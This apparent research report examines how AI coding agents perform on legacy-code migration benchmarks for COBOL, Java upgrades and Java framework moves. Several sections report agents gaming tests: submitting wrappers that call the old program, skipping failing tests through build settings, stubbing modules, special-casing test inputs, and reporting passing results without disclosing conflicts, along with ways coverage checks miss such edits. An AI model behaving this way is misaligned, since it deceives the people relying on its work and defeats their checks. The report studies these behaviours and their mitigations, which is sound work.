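| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% | 10 of 12 |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 6 | 66.9% | 5 of 24 |
| 50,000 lines or more | 12 | 15.3% | 0 of 48 |

Agents stopped fully reproducing programs much sooner than the average pass rate suggests. In the middle group, they passed two-thirds of the tests but fully reproduced about one program in five. The largest program any agent reproduced had 19,300 lines.

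Program size alone does not explain the scores. Claude passed about half of the tests on a 147,000-line tool for filtering data, while no agent passed more than 11% on a 55,300-line task manager. The program closest to ordinary business software was Ledger, a 50,000-line accounting program, and the best run on it passed 9.1% of the tests. One agent's 4,773-line version could do basic accounting but left out most of the reports.

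This was typical of the large programs. Agents stopped long before they were finished, after translating the most visible features. On the task manager, they usually implemented 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands. For a 122,000-line website generator, one agent wrote 1,059 lines. The time limit was four hours, but the average run lasted between 16 and 39 minutes, depending on the agent. Nearly all the results compiled, so checking only that the new program started would not have revealed the missing features.

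In other runs, one small mistake made a nearly complete translation fail most of its tests. One agent rewrote a tool that counts lines of code, but its count was off by one, so it failed 96% of the tests. Another agent passed 99.5% on the same tool. The pass rate makes the first agent's work look much worse than it is, because a programmer could fix the error in minutes once someone found it.

More attempts helped much more with one of the two problems than with the other. In an early trial on ten of the programs, Li and colleagues ran five fresh sessions of Claude Code in the same folder, each continuing from the previous one's work. The pass rate on the line counter rose from 7.6% after the first session to 96.4% after the fifth, while the task manager's rose from 19.9% to 21.1%. Later sessions could find a bug, but they didn't add the dozens of commands missing from the task manager.

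Some failures came from features that look equivalent in two languages but behave differently. A program that searches code for leaked passwords relies on text patterns, and the pattern libraries of Go and Rust support slightly different syntax. Some patterns that worked in the original found nothing in the translation and raised no error. Both runs with GPT-5.2 passed less than 6% of the tests on this program. A company moving from COBOL faces the same kind of problem with its decimal arithmetic.

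The models in this study are about a year old, and newer ones do better on large jobs. On Vals AI's command-line tools, the score rose from 35.2% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 65.5% with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 23.8% with GPT-5.4 to 63.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer agents may also be less likely to quit early. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged three hours and 20 minutes of work per task. So the sharp drop that Li and colleagues found would probably come at a larger size today, but there is little reason to think it has gone away.

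### When the new program runs the old one

Hidden tests make it hard for an agent to write the expected answers into its code, but they don't stop it from submitting a wrapper, a small new program that passes every request to the old one and returns the output. A wrapper gives the right answer on every input, hidden or not, because the original program still computes it.

Before their main experiment, Li and colleagues saw that an agent could pass the tests without translating the program. OpenAI's Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests on ten programs, but when they read the code, they found that only three of the ten were real translations. Five were wrappers, and two relied on outside libraries or existing versions of the program. Claude Code wrote real translations of nine of the ten programs but scored lower because its translations had bugs.

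In its recorded reasoning on the data-filtering tool, Codex considered the job too big, thought of running the existing program and noted that this "feels like cheating". It then decided that users might accept a wrapper given the time constraints. The instructions at that stage asked for a translation but did not explicitly rule out a wrapper. Li and colleagues added a rule against wrappers and ready-made substitutes, warned that offenders would score zero, and found no more of them in the main experiment. Codex CLI scored 30.4% in that experiment, although the set of programs was also larger by then.

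For a company trying to leave COBOL, a wrapper around the old COBOL program would be one of the worst results. It would pass every parity check, even a strict byte-for-byte comparison, but the company would still need the mainframe, the old program and the people who understand it, plus a layer of new code on top. Vals AI's checker inspects the submission itself and gives zero to wrappers, copied reference files and hardcoded outputs. It also confirms that the program is written in the required language. More simply, a company can run the tests on a machine without the old program.

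### Inputs that no test tries

Parity tests cover only the inputs tried, so someone has to find the inputs that matter. For example, a COBOL program may have a branch that runs only for a widow's pension paid abroad in a leap year.

Ferenczi and colleagues built a method for finding such inputs, called the Locksmith Loop. They take the COBOL program and its Java translation off the mainframe and run both on ordinary computers, using simulated replies (mocks) in place of the outside systems the programs depend on. An agent varies these replies to reach new branches of the program. When the agent stops reaching new branches, an analyser looks for the condition blocking it, such as a status code that no simulated reply has contained, and the search continues from there. An ordinary program compares the outputs of the two versions, so no language model decides whether they match.

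The evaluation covered three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. The tests reached nearly all of the code in the two open-source programs and 91.9% of the branches in the third, an internal program resembling production code. The Java version matched the COBOL version in every test that the method accepted.

This good result fits with OpenAI's high success rate, at least for programs of a few thousand lines. But 8.1% of the branches in the internal program never ran, so nobody knows whether the two versions agree there. Those branches may hardly ever run in production either, but they may also handle the program's rare and expensive cases. The simulated replies are another weak point, because a real database can return things nobody thought to simulate.

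### How fast agents are improving at COBOL

Vals AI's overall score rose 34.9 points from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 5.5, but almost none of the rise came from COBOL. The two models' calculated COBOL scores are 68.5% and 69.9% respectively, so the command-line tools account for about 34.5 points of the rise.

COBOL scores rose quickly before levelling off. Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, scored zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 37%, and GPT-5.4, available by April, was already near the ceiling. Gemini 3 Flash is a cheap model, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the pace. After that, the benchmark could no longer measure improvement, and 25 models ended up tied.

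Models still had room to improve on OpenAI's other evaluation, MultiLangBench. Miranda reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged a success rate of 87.4% across the 20 languages, compared with 26.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose from 10.9% to 72.1% in COBOL and from 21.4% to 83.5% in Fortran. COBOL remained below the average, but its gain was large and is much clearer evidence of progress than the Vals AI scores. In April, the best agent in Legacy-Bench had solved only about a third of the COBOL tasks.

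GPT-5.6 Sol was the weak model in OpenAI's comparison, yet its calculated score for moving COBOL systems to Java is 70%, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's. Agents could apparently read COBOL well enough to rewrite it in Java some time before they could write a large program in COBOL. That makes sense, because a migration requires the agent to write only in a language it knows well.

The recent gains should therefore matter most to companies that intend to keep their COBOL and have agents maintain it. Even for them, MultiLangBench is an imperfect guide. An agent building a database engine from an empty folder can organise the program as it likes, but one changing a single deduction in an old payroll program has to work around decades of other people's decisions and leave nearly all of them unchanged.

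## FreshBrew: Java upgrades and agents that game the tests

Companies also run a lot of old Java, and many want to upgrade it to a newer version. This is a smaller job than rewriting COBOL, but success is easier to fake because the tests are part of the project and the agent can edit them. The COBOL benchmarks kept their scoring tests hidden. An agent told to make the build pass can repair the code, but it can also remove the failing tests, switch off the module they cover, or replace the module with a stub, a placeholder that does nothing.

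May, Misra and colleagues (2025) designed *FreshBrew*, a benchmark of Java upgrades, to keep agents from inflating their scores by gaming the tests. Three of the six researchers work at Google.

### Choosing the projects

The researchers started with the 30,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub that use Maven, a tool that compiles a project and runs its tests. Of these, 6,554 built and passed all their tests on Java 8. The researchers dropped the projects that also built on Java 17 without changes, which left 1,746. They could measure test coverage for 1,214 of these, and kept the 284 whose tests ran at least half of the code. Removing projects with restrictive licences left 228.

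FreshBrew requires a minimum level of test coverage because passing tests mean little if they run hardly any of the program's code. The requirement also helps the researchers detect when an agent removes tests, since coverage usually falls. But it excluded 77% of the projects whose coverage they could measure. Those were popular projects with passing tests, so few legacy systems would qualify.

The task is to move a project from Java 8 to either Java 17 or Java 21. Programs break because newer versions block access to internal parts of Java that older code relied on, and because many libraries have to be upgraded at the same time. May and colleagues cite a study of more than 22,000 Java library packages in which about a third of releases broke something.

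Each agent could read and write files, search the web and run Maven, and had up to 100 steps. Its instructions prohibited deleting or commenting out tests. They described a successful Maven run as "how we are going to evaluate your success" and did not mention coverage.

### The scores

| Model or tool | Passed the tests, Java 17 | Overall success, Java 17 | Overall success, Java 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
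| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.7% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 30.9% | 24.9% |
| o3-mini | 36.9% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Arcee Coder-Large | 22.8% | 21.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 | 18.0% | 15.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7% | 10.7% | 12.4% |
| OpenRewrite (rule-based) | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

All percentages are shares of the 228 projects. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones would almost certainly score much higher. Each agent tried each project once, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. The revised paper gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 52.3% on Java 17, but an abstract that May and colleagues published on Google's research site gives 56.5%.

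For most models, upgrading to Java 21 was only slightly harder than upgrading to Java 17. The exception was o3-mini, which did far worse on Java 21, and nobody has explained why. Larger projects were harder for every model, whether the researchers measured size by lines of code, number of tests or number of libraries.

OpenRewrite, the rule-based tool, applies changes that experts have written in advance, such as replacing an outdated command with its successor. It could not process 69 of the projects, and these counted as failures. Of the other 159, 78% compiled after its changes, but only about 10% passed the tests. The comparison is a little unfair, as May and colleagues acknowledge, because OpenRewrite's makers intended it to save programmers time and leave them the hard parts. An agent can look up an unfamiliar error and try a fix, while OpenRewrite does nothing if it has no rule for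 the case.

### Three conditions for success

An upgrade counts as successful in FreshBrew only if it meets three conditions:

1. The project compiles on the new version of Java.
2. All the original tests pass without modification.
3. The share of lines that the tests run falls by no more than five percentage points from what it was on Java 8.

Compiling is weak evidence that an upgrade works. GPT-4o's upgrades compiled on 64% of projects, but only about half of those passed the tests. The condition on tests is stricter, but Maven runs only the tests that a project's settings include, so it can report complete success even when part of the test suite is switched off. The coverage condition is meant to detect this.

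Suppose a project has 10,000 lines of code and 200 tests that run 7,000 of those lines, so its coverage is 70%. After the move to Java 17, 12 tests fail, all of them for the module that exports data. No other test runs that module's 800 lines. The agent can't find the fault, so it changes the settings to skip the 12 tests. The remaining 188 pass, and Maven reports success. But the tests now run only 6,200 lines. Coverage has dropped eight points to 62%, so FreshBrew counts the upgrade as a failure.

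On Java 17, every agent produced some upgrades that passed the tests but failed the coverage condition. These made up between 7% and 25% of the upgrades that passed the tests, depending on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was about 25 projects out of 144. None of OpenRewrite's successful upgrades failed on coverage, as one would expect of a tool that isn't designed to make tests pass, but there were only about 16 of them.

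May and colleagues set the limit on coverage loss at five points after examining 50 upgrade attempts. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop above five points came from what they classed as reward hacking. Many cases of reward hacking also fell below the limit, where coverage alone could not distinguish them from legitimate changes. The overall success rates therefore probably still include some gamed upgrades.

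### What a coverage check misses

A slightly different example would pass the check. If only the 12 skipped tests ran 400 of the lines, rather than 800, coverage would fall to 66% and the upgrade would count as a success. If other tests also ran those lines, coverage would not fall at all. In the billing program with the 2% late fee, a company could lose its only test of the rounding rule without losing any coverage, because the $100.00 test runs the same code.

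A less obvious gap is that an agent could delete the whole module. May and colleagues write that this would lower coverage too, but the deleted lines disappear from both the number of lines run and the total. In the example, the tests would run 6,200 of the 9,200 remaining lines, or 67.4%, a drop of only 2.6 points, even though the program could no longer export data. Coverage would rise if the tests had covered the deleted module less thoroughly than the rest of the program. Replacing the module with a stub has nearly the same effect.

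Test coverage also can't show whether a line now produces a wrong amount. Catching that error requires testing the program's behavior. ScarfBench, a later benchmark, does this by running the finished applications.

### Legitimate updates, honest mistakes and gaming

May and colleagues describe three cases of what they call reward hacking, but one looks more like a mistake. o3-mini updated the libraries of an ordering system until everything compiled and the tests passed. During one test, the program failed to find the component that tracks shipments, but its code caught the error and logged it, so the test still passed and the agent accepted the result. There is no sign that the agent was trying to get round the tests. The shipment tracker no longer worked, and only the fall in test coverage revealed this.

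Gemini 2.5 Flash did game the tests on another project. When two tests failed on the new version of Java, the agent changed the build settings to exclude them. It technically followed its instructions, because it did not delete or comment out any tests.

The third case is harder to judge because the test did need changing. It relied on a detail of how Java 8 loads code, which Java's makers had never guaranteed and which changed in Java 9. A programmer would have rewritten the test to do the same check in a modern way. GPT-4.1 instead changed it to be skipped on newer versions of Java. FreshBrew's rule against modified tests would, if applied strictly, fail the programmer as well.

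The same edit to a test can be a legitimate update, an honest mistake or gaming, depending on what the agent knew. In a hypothetical upgrade, an old test expects an invoice to contain "5 Jan 2026 15:00", but the new version of Java puts a comma after the year. The agent adds the comma to the expected text, and the test passes. The update is legitimate if the agent first confirmed that only people read the invoices. It is an honest mistake if the agent assumed so, but another program reads the time from a fixed position on the line. It is gaming if the agent knew about that program and changed the test anyway to get a passing build. In all three cases, a reviewer who looks at the diff (the list of changed lines) sees only the added comma.

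Test edits are harder to judge during an upgrade. In ordinary maintenance, existing tests should keep passing, so a reviewer can treat any edit to them as suspicious. During an upgrade, some old tests become wrong, and the agent has to change them to finish the job. To tell these edits from attempts to game the tests, the reviewer needs to know what the agent checked and why it made the change, which may appear in the record of its work but not in the code.

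Even with that record, judges can disagree about whether an agent cheated. In one experiment in *ProgramBench* (2026), agents with internet access had to rebuild programs from scratch and were told not to cheat. Nine AI judges then looked for violations, mostly agents looking up the original source code. For the three stronger models, a majority of judges flagged 20–36% of the tasks, but the judges disagreed on 40–57%. A single dissenter among the nine may be enough to count as disagreement, so the second range may somewhat overstate how divided they were. Even so, the number of tasks counted as gamed depends a good deal on who judges them.

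### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. An agent could therefore pass only by taking a shortcut, so the researchers did not have to judge its intentions. In one version, they altered a single expected value, so that a test might require a function for finding prime numbers to reject 7. In the other, they added a second test that contradicted an existing one. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

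In October 2025, the rates of gaming the tests were high on tasks from SWE-bench, where the agent works on a real project with many files. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed 2.9% of the small programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench with one altered value. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models often left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised the test inputs or interfered with how the test compared its results.

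Some of the tasks were faulty. In a later experiment that reused them, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the alterations had broken the test files. It isn't clear which way this biased the original cheating rates. The faults could have lowered them, because an agent can't pass a broken test file by writing special code, or raised them, because an agent that repaired the file in good faith would count as cheating. The puzzles had almost no such faults.

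Cheating was also harder to detect on the larger projects. Zhong and colleagues had language models check the agents' records for cheating, and the models caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

### Rates in late 2026

Two studies have since run similar tests on current models. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), agents wrote 20 small Python functions, such as a palindrome checker. Each function had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Agents were told to follow the specification and not edit the tests, but also that the team would accept the work when all the tests passed. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench puzzles from ImpossibleBench.

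| Model | Gamed the tests, Ozer and Nti | Gamed the tests, Ghosh (one altered value) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 3.3% |

No model passed Ghosh's tasks with contradictory tests, and including them lowers the rates to 21.7% for Sonnet, 2.8% for Opus and 1.7% for Haiku.

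Sonnet 5.5 never gamed a test in 120 attempts in Ozer and Nti's study, but it did so in 39 of 90 attempts in Ghosh's study a month later. Ghosh used harder puzzles and different instructions, and either could explain the difference. A company can't judge a model's honesty from a single benchmark, because a model that never games the tests there may still do so on another task.

In 97% of the runs with gaming in Ozer and Nti's study, the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. Only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly to the user. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of 83 cases and asked for the test to be corrected, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120. When an agent has gamed a test, a report that all tests pass is more misleading because it is literally true.

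Among the three models that gamed tests in the main experiment, telling the agent that it had failed repeatedly and been criticized raised the rate of gaming from 68% to 86%, while threatening to shut it down made no difference. The comparison was not part of the registered plan, so it needs repeating, especially since legacy work involves plenty of repeated failure.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, also detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR tries to estimate the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model fails half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted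 as success.

The impossible tasks measure what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, so the results don't mean that agents game the tests in most of their everyday work. When agents can succeed honestly, the rates are much lower. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) set tasks that agents could solve with tools and found rates from 0% to 13.9%, though it tested older models. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks from its own staff, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest rate of misbehaviour shown was about 0.25%. At that rate, a company that gives agents 10,000 tasks a month would have about 25 such cases to find.

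### What reduces gaming

Instructions can greatly reduce test gaming and take little effort to add. When Ghosh added the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", Sonnet 5.5 gamed one of 60 tasks instead of 22. With the sentence "This session is recorded", it gamed six. Neither sentence made it noticeably worse at the unaltered tasks. Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority over the tests and that they could leave a test failing and report the conflict. With that instruction, none of the seven models gamed a test in 280 runs, although five had done so before.

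The instruction in Ozer and Nti's study probably worked so well because it resolved an ambiguity. The agents had orders to follow the specification, but their team would accept only passing tests, and many of them put the tests first. Telling them which to follow, and that an honest failure was fine, removed the reason for the shortcut.

Instructions have helped less on larger projects. In ImpossibleBench, stricter wording reduced the rate at which GPT-5 gamed the tests from 92% to 1% on puzzles with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5's rate on the SWE-bench tasks fell further, from 54% to 9%, when Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. On Anthropic's own impossible coding problems in April 2026, an instruction against hacking reduced Claude Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5%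 to 20.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 45.0% to 37.5%, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the company's report on Mythos Preview.

Companies can also restrict access to the tests. In ImpossibleBench, hiding them reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents did worse on the ordinary tasks because they had less to check their work against. Making the tests read-only restored their performance on those tasks. It also stopped agents from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but they could still write code that recognised the test inputs. In a Java upgrade, read-only tests also prevent the agent from fixing tests that the new version has made obsolete.

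Training is the other way to reduce cheating, but only the model's maker can change it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers cheating during training, meaning looking for answers or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. On a large group of coding tasks, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's attempts at a task, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models. That is an improvement, but the models still tried to cheat in 20–28% of attempts on the tasks used for the comparison, so the low figure mostly reflects how rarely cheating earned a reward when they tried it.

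Training can also teach a model to take shortcuts. Anthropic found that about half of the environments in which it trained the model to operate a computer either rewarded shortcuts or made them possible, and the behaviour carried over to new tasks. Anthropic has removed those environments from future training until it can fix them.

### How much of this comes from legacy code

Nobody has measured how often agents game the tests on a real legacy system. FreshBrew comes closest, but its projects are popular and well tested, and most of the code dates from 2018 or later. ImpossibleBench uses clean repositories and programming puzzles, and the two studies from late 2026 use single functions. OpenAI's Codex CLI submitted wrappers in place of translations, which is further evidence of gaming in migration work, but those programs were open-source too.

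Agents may game tests more often in legacy systems. ImpossibleBench had to create contradictions between tests and specifications artificially, but old systems often already contain tests that record bugs as correct behaviour, and no honest fix can pass them. The most effective instruction in these studies was to put the specification first, which helps little when there is no specification. In a legacy system the test may be the only statement of what the program should do, and it may be right even when the request contradicts it. It is safer to tell the agent to stop and ask, provided someone who knows the answer is still available.

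Coverage would not be much protection either. If a program's tests run only 4% of its lines, an agent could delete every test and coverage would fall by just four points, which is within FreshBrew's limit.

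## ScarfBench: moving business applications between Java frameworks

Upgrading the Java version changes little of a program's structure, but companies sometimes need to move an application to a different framework, which changes most of it. A framework is ready-made code that runs an application and calls the company's own code when a request comes in. Most enterprise Java applications use Spring, Jakarta EE or Quarkus. The framework creates the application's objects and gives each one the other objects it needs (dependency injection), reads settings such as the database's address (configuration), and saves data to the database and loads it back (persistence). Each framework does these jobs differently.

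*SCARFBENCH* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 204 migrations of business applications between Java frameworks. Many of the migrated applications compiled and started, but only one passed all its tests.

### Three stages

The benchmark has 34 applications. Java experts wrote each one in all three frameworks, so each allows six possible migrations from one framework to another. Twenty-nine are small applications, such as a shopping cart or an address book, that each focus on one part of enterprise Java. The other five are whole applications: a stock-trading site, a cargo tracker, a veterinary clinic, a coffee shop and a blogging site.

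The agent gets a working application and the name of the target framework, but not the experts' version. Its result then goes through three stages:

1. Build: the code has to compile and package.
2. Deploy: the application has to start in a container within a time limit and signal that it is ready.
3. Behaviour: tests open pages, fill in forms and send web requests, and check the responses.

An application that fails one stage scores zero on the later ones. The tests run from outside the application because a migration is supposed to change its code. An application could enter the benchmark only after all three expert versions passed these tests.

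An agent should not be able to pass by returning the original application, because the test environment starts each application with the target framework's own command (Krishna, McGinn and Pavuluri, 2026, *Scarf Benchmark* dataset page).

### From a successful build to correct behaviour

Each agent tried each migration once with a single long prompt and once with a guide to moving between those two frameworks, which listed equivalent libraries, settings and code. The table shows the results with the guides. The "built" and "started" columns give the share of migrations that reached each stage, and the last column in each group gives the share of all tests passed.

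| Agent and model | Small: built | Small: started | Small: tests passed | Whole: built | Whole: started | Whole: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 61% | 15% | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 72% | 52% | 14% | 57% | 7% | 0% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 79% | 52% | 14% | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen CLI, Qwen3.5 | 68% | 36% | 11% | 43% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 28% | 7% | 63% | 40% | 12% |

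The build rates for Claude Code and Qwen CLI come from the paper's breakdown by migration direction. The paper's summary gives higher rates that don't match this breakdown, such as 93% for Claude Code on the small applications.

Five agents each attempted 204 migrations, for a total of 1,020 attempts. Based on the percentages, about 727 attempts compiled, about 420 started, and at most one passed every test. A company that accepted every migration that compiled would therefore have accepted more than 700 faulty ones. If it had also required the application to start, it would still have accepted about 420.

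The direction of the move mattered more than the choice of agent. These are averages for the small applications across the five agents:

| Move | Built | Started | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring to Quarkus | 82% | 59% | 33% |
| Quarkus to Spring | 88% | 63% | 30% |
| Jakarta EE to Spring | 94% | 43% | 3% |
| Jakarta EE to Quarkus | 86% | 43% | 3% |
| Quarkus to Jakarta EE | 48% | 30% | 3% |
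| Spring to Jakarta EE | 52% | 36% | 2% |

The build results support Pavuluri and colleagues' conclusion that Jakarta EE is the hardest target, but the test results do not. Agents did just as badly on the tests when they moved applications away from Jakarta EE, even though nearly all of the moves to Spring compiled. Those moves to Spring are the benchmark's clearest example of a high build rate alongside poor test results.

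On whole applications, Claude Code passed half of the tests when moving from Spring to Quarkus and no more than 9% in any other direction. Its overall pass rate of 12% therefore comes largely from the five Spring-to-Quarkus migrations.

### A port number and a missing page

A port mismatch may explain part of the trouble with Jakarta EE. The benchmark's Jakarta EE applications run on Open Liberty, a server that listens for requests on port 9080. Agents moving these applications to another framework often kept the setting `httpPort=9080`, but the tests connect to port 8080.

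Pavuluri and colleagues identify a port mismatch as the most common single bug among the configuration failures. An application set to port 9080 instead of 8080 still compiles and starts without an error, but the tests fail because they try to connect on port 8080. The migration then scores zero even if every business rule in it is right. Depending on the run, the bug appeared at the deploy stage or in the tests.

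Whether this was the agent's mistake depends on what its instructions said about the port. Keeping port 9080 would be correct if a company's other systems called the application on that port. Either way, a programmer could fix the port number in a minute, so a nearly finished migration can score zero.

In another migration, to Spring, the agent converted a web service, which other programs call, but left out the pages that people use. The application compiled and started, but a test that requested the page `/order.xhtml` got a 404 ("not found") error. Fixing this would take real work, but the company would learn of the problem as soon as someone tried to open the page.

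### Why the compiler misses these faults

A Java compiler checks that code fits together, for example that a method being called exists and receives the right type of data. It doesn't check the settings files that a framework reads when the application starts, and it can't determine which objects the framework will supply.

When experts moved the veterinary clinic application from Spring to Jakarta EE, many details it depends on ended up in places the compiler doesn't check. In Spring, one part of the database code was a three-line interface from which the framework generated the queries. In Jakarta EE, it became a 14-line class with handwritten queries, plus separate settings files. A name in the Java code also had to match a name in one of those files. If an agent misspells it, the code still compiles, and the mistake appears only when the application runs.

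Dependency injection fails in a similar way. In one migrated application, two objects could both serve as the default for running background tasks, and the framework stopped because it couldn't determine which to use. In others, it found no suitable object. The compiler reported neither problem because the code specified only the type of object needed.

An agent can also lose behaviour that the application's programmers never wrote, even if it translates every line of the company's code correctly. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE Refactor Bench* that an agent changing frameworks mostly has to reproduce what the old framework did for the application, such as how it reported errors or converted the values in a request.

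Most of these faults are easier to find than a wrong amount in a COBOL file, because they produce an error once somebody starts the application and uses it. The agents' instructions may have discouraged them from doing so. The long prompt told them to run and test the application, but the workflow in the guides told them only to fix errors until the build succeeded and then write a report.

The guides still helped most agents. With them, Gemini CLI got 61% of the small applications to start, up from 7%, and passed 15% of tests, up from 2%. Part of this gain may have come from learning what the test environment required, since the Jakarta EE guides were written for Open Liberty. But Claude Code passed fewer tests on the small applications with the guides, dropping from 12% to 7%.

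### The kinds of failure

Experts read failed migrations and drew up 13 categories of failure. Two language models then sorted the failures into these categories, and the experts settled the disagreements. The paper gives percentages for each agent, and the table shows the simple averages across agents. The percentages within each stage add up to about 100%.

| Stage | Kind of failure | Small applications | Whole applications |
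|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Library missing or unavailable | 45% | 24% |
| Build | Code does not compile | 29% | 30% |
| Build | Build tool's plugin missing or broken | 18% | 22% |
| Build | Wrong project structure | 7% | 24% |
| Deploy | Wrong settings or general start-up error | 36% | 14% |
| Deploy | Missing file or package | 26% | 32% |
| Deploy | Connection failure or timeout | 17% | 14% |
| Deploy | Dependency injection, database or missing class | 12% | 33% |
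| Deploy | Container stopped | 9% | 7% |
| Behaviour | Tests cannot reach the application or read its response | 47% | – |
| Behaviour | Page or address missing | 27% | – |
| Behaviour | Wrong content | 22% | – |
| Behaviour | Server error | 3% | – |

Too few whole applications reached the tests for percentages to mean much there.

Even at the build stage, code that didn't compile caused less than a third of the failures. The rest came from libraries, plugins and project layout. At the deploy stage, dependency injection, databases and missing classes caused about a third of the failures in the whole applications but only 12% in the small ones, as one would expect when more parts have to work together.

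Nearly half of the test failures in the small applications were connection or format problems, such as using the wrong port. Only about a fifth were wrong content, which is closer to what a business user would call a bug. That low share doesn't mean the business logic was mostly right, because a test can't check the logic of an application it can't reach.

The test environment may have caused some failures. In one run, the 90-second limit expired while Open Liberty was still installing its components. With the guides, Claude Code made 58 attempts to move a small application to Jakarta EE. About 34 of the results compiled, but none started. Connection failures and timeouts made up 40% of Claude Code's deploy failures on small applications, compared with 4–16% for the other agents. Slow installation could explain some of these failures, but the paper doesn't break the category down far enough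 to tell.

The benchmark does not measure how often the agents noticed their own failures. The agents had instructions to record their actions and errors in a file. Pavuluri and colleagues have released the records of the runs but did not compare the agents' reports with the test results.

### What the tests leave out

Few migrations passed, but some of the tests are lenient. For the stock-trading site, the written specification of a purchase requires a new order, a fee of $24.95, a matching fall in the account balance and a new holding. The test only enters a quantity, presses the buy button and checks whether the resulting page contains a word such as "order" or "buy". In the Quarkus version, the word "error" also passes. If the page has no buy button, the test skips that step and searches the page anyway. A migrated site could therefore pass while charging the wrong fee or none, and on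 a real trading site this silent breakage would cost money with every purchase.

The larger applications also have few tests for their size. The coffee shop application has about 61,500 lines, including settings and web pages, and 9 to 11 tests, depending on the framework. Pavuluri and colleagues don't report test coverage, and they acknowledge that an application could pass every test and still have defects.

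Other tests may be too strict. The Jakarta EE version of the veterinary clinic comes from a richer original, with fields such as email address and postcode that the other two versions lack. It has 36 tests, while the others have 13 each. An agent moving the clinic from Spring to Jakarta EE may therefore be tested on features that its starting application never had.

### Samples, and newer models

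All 34 applications in *ScarfBench* are closer to samples than to production systems, although the project's website (IBM, 2026) describes the larger ones as "production-grade". The small ones come from the official Jakarta EE examples and have roughly 500 to 2,000 lines. The larger ones include the reference applications for Spring and Jakarta EE and a trading site that IBM built as a benchmark. They are public, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. The experts also wrote the three versions for the benchmark, so the code has none of the patches and forgotten rules that build up in a system over decades. A company's own application would probably be harder to move.

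The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. IBM keeps a public leaderboard for the benchmark, but no results for newer models seem to have appeared. The closest substitute is a study by Hong and colleagues, who tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 migrations of open-source software in August 2026. Seven of those migrations were between frameworks, but not between the three frameworks in ScarfBench.

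Those agents got much closer to a correct result. In 340 of the 520 runs, the agent replaced the old technology. Of these, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but only 26%, or 88 runs, passed all of them. In another 30 runs, the agent kept the old behaviour by skipping the migration. Hong and colleagues found these with a separate check of the code.

They then had six other agents spend an hour each looking for differences between the old and new versions of the 88 that had passed everything. The agents found at least one difference in 60 of the 88. Pavuluri and colleagues did not do this kind of search, so even the one ScarfBench migration that passed all its tests may not behave exactly like the original.

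## SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone: many changes in a row

Maintenance is a long series of changes, each starting from the code the last one left, whereas a framework migration is one large job. Most benchmarks give the agent correct code at the start of every task, so a mistake in one task can't affect the next. SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone, both from March 2026, make the agent build on its own earlier work. Most models tested on SWE-CI broke previously working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. In SWE-Milestone, models that scored above 80% on separate tasks scored at most 38% on the same tasks in sequence.

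### The loop in SWE-CI

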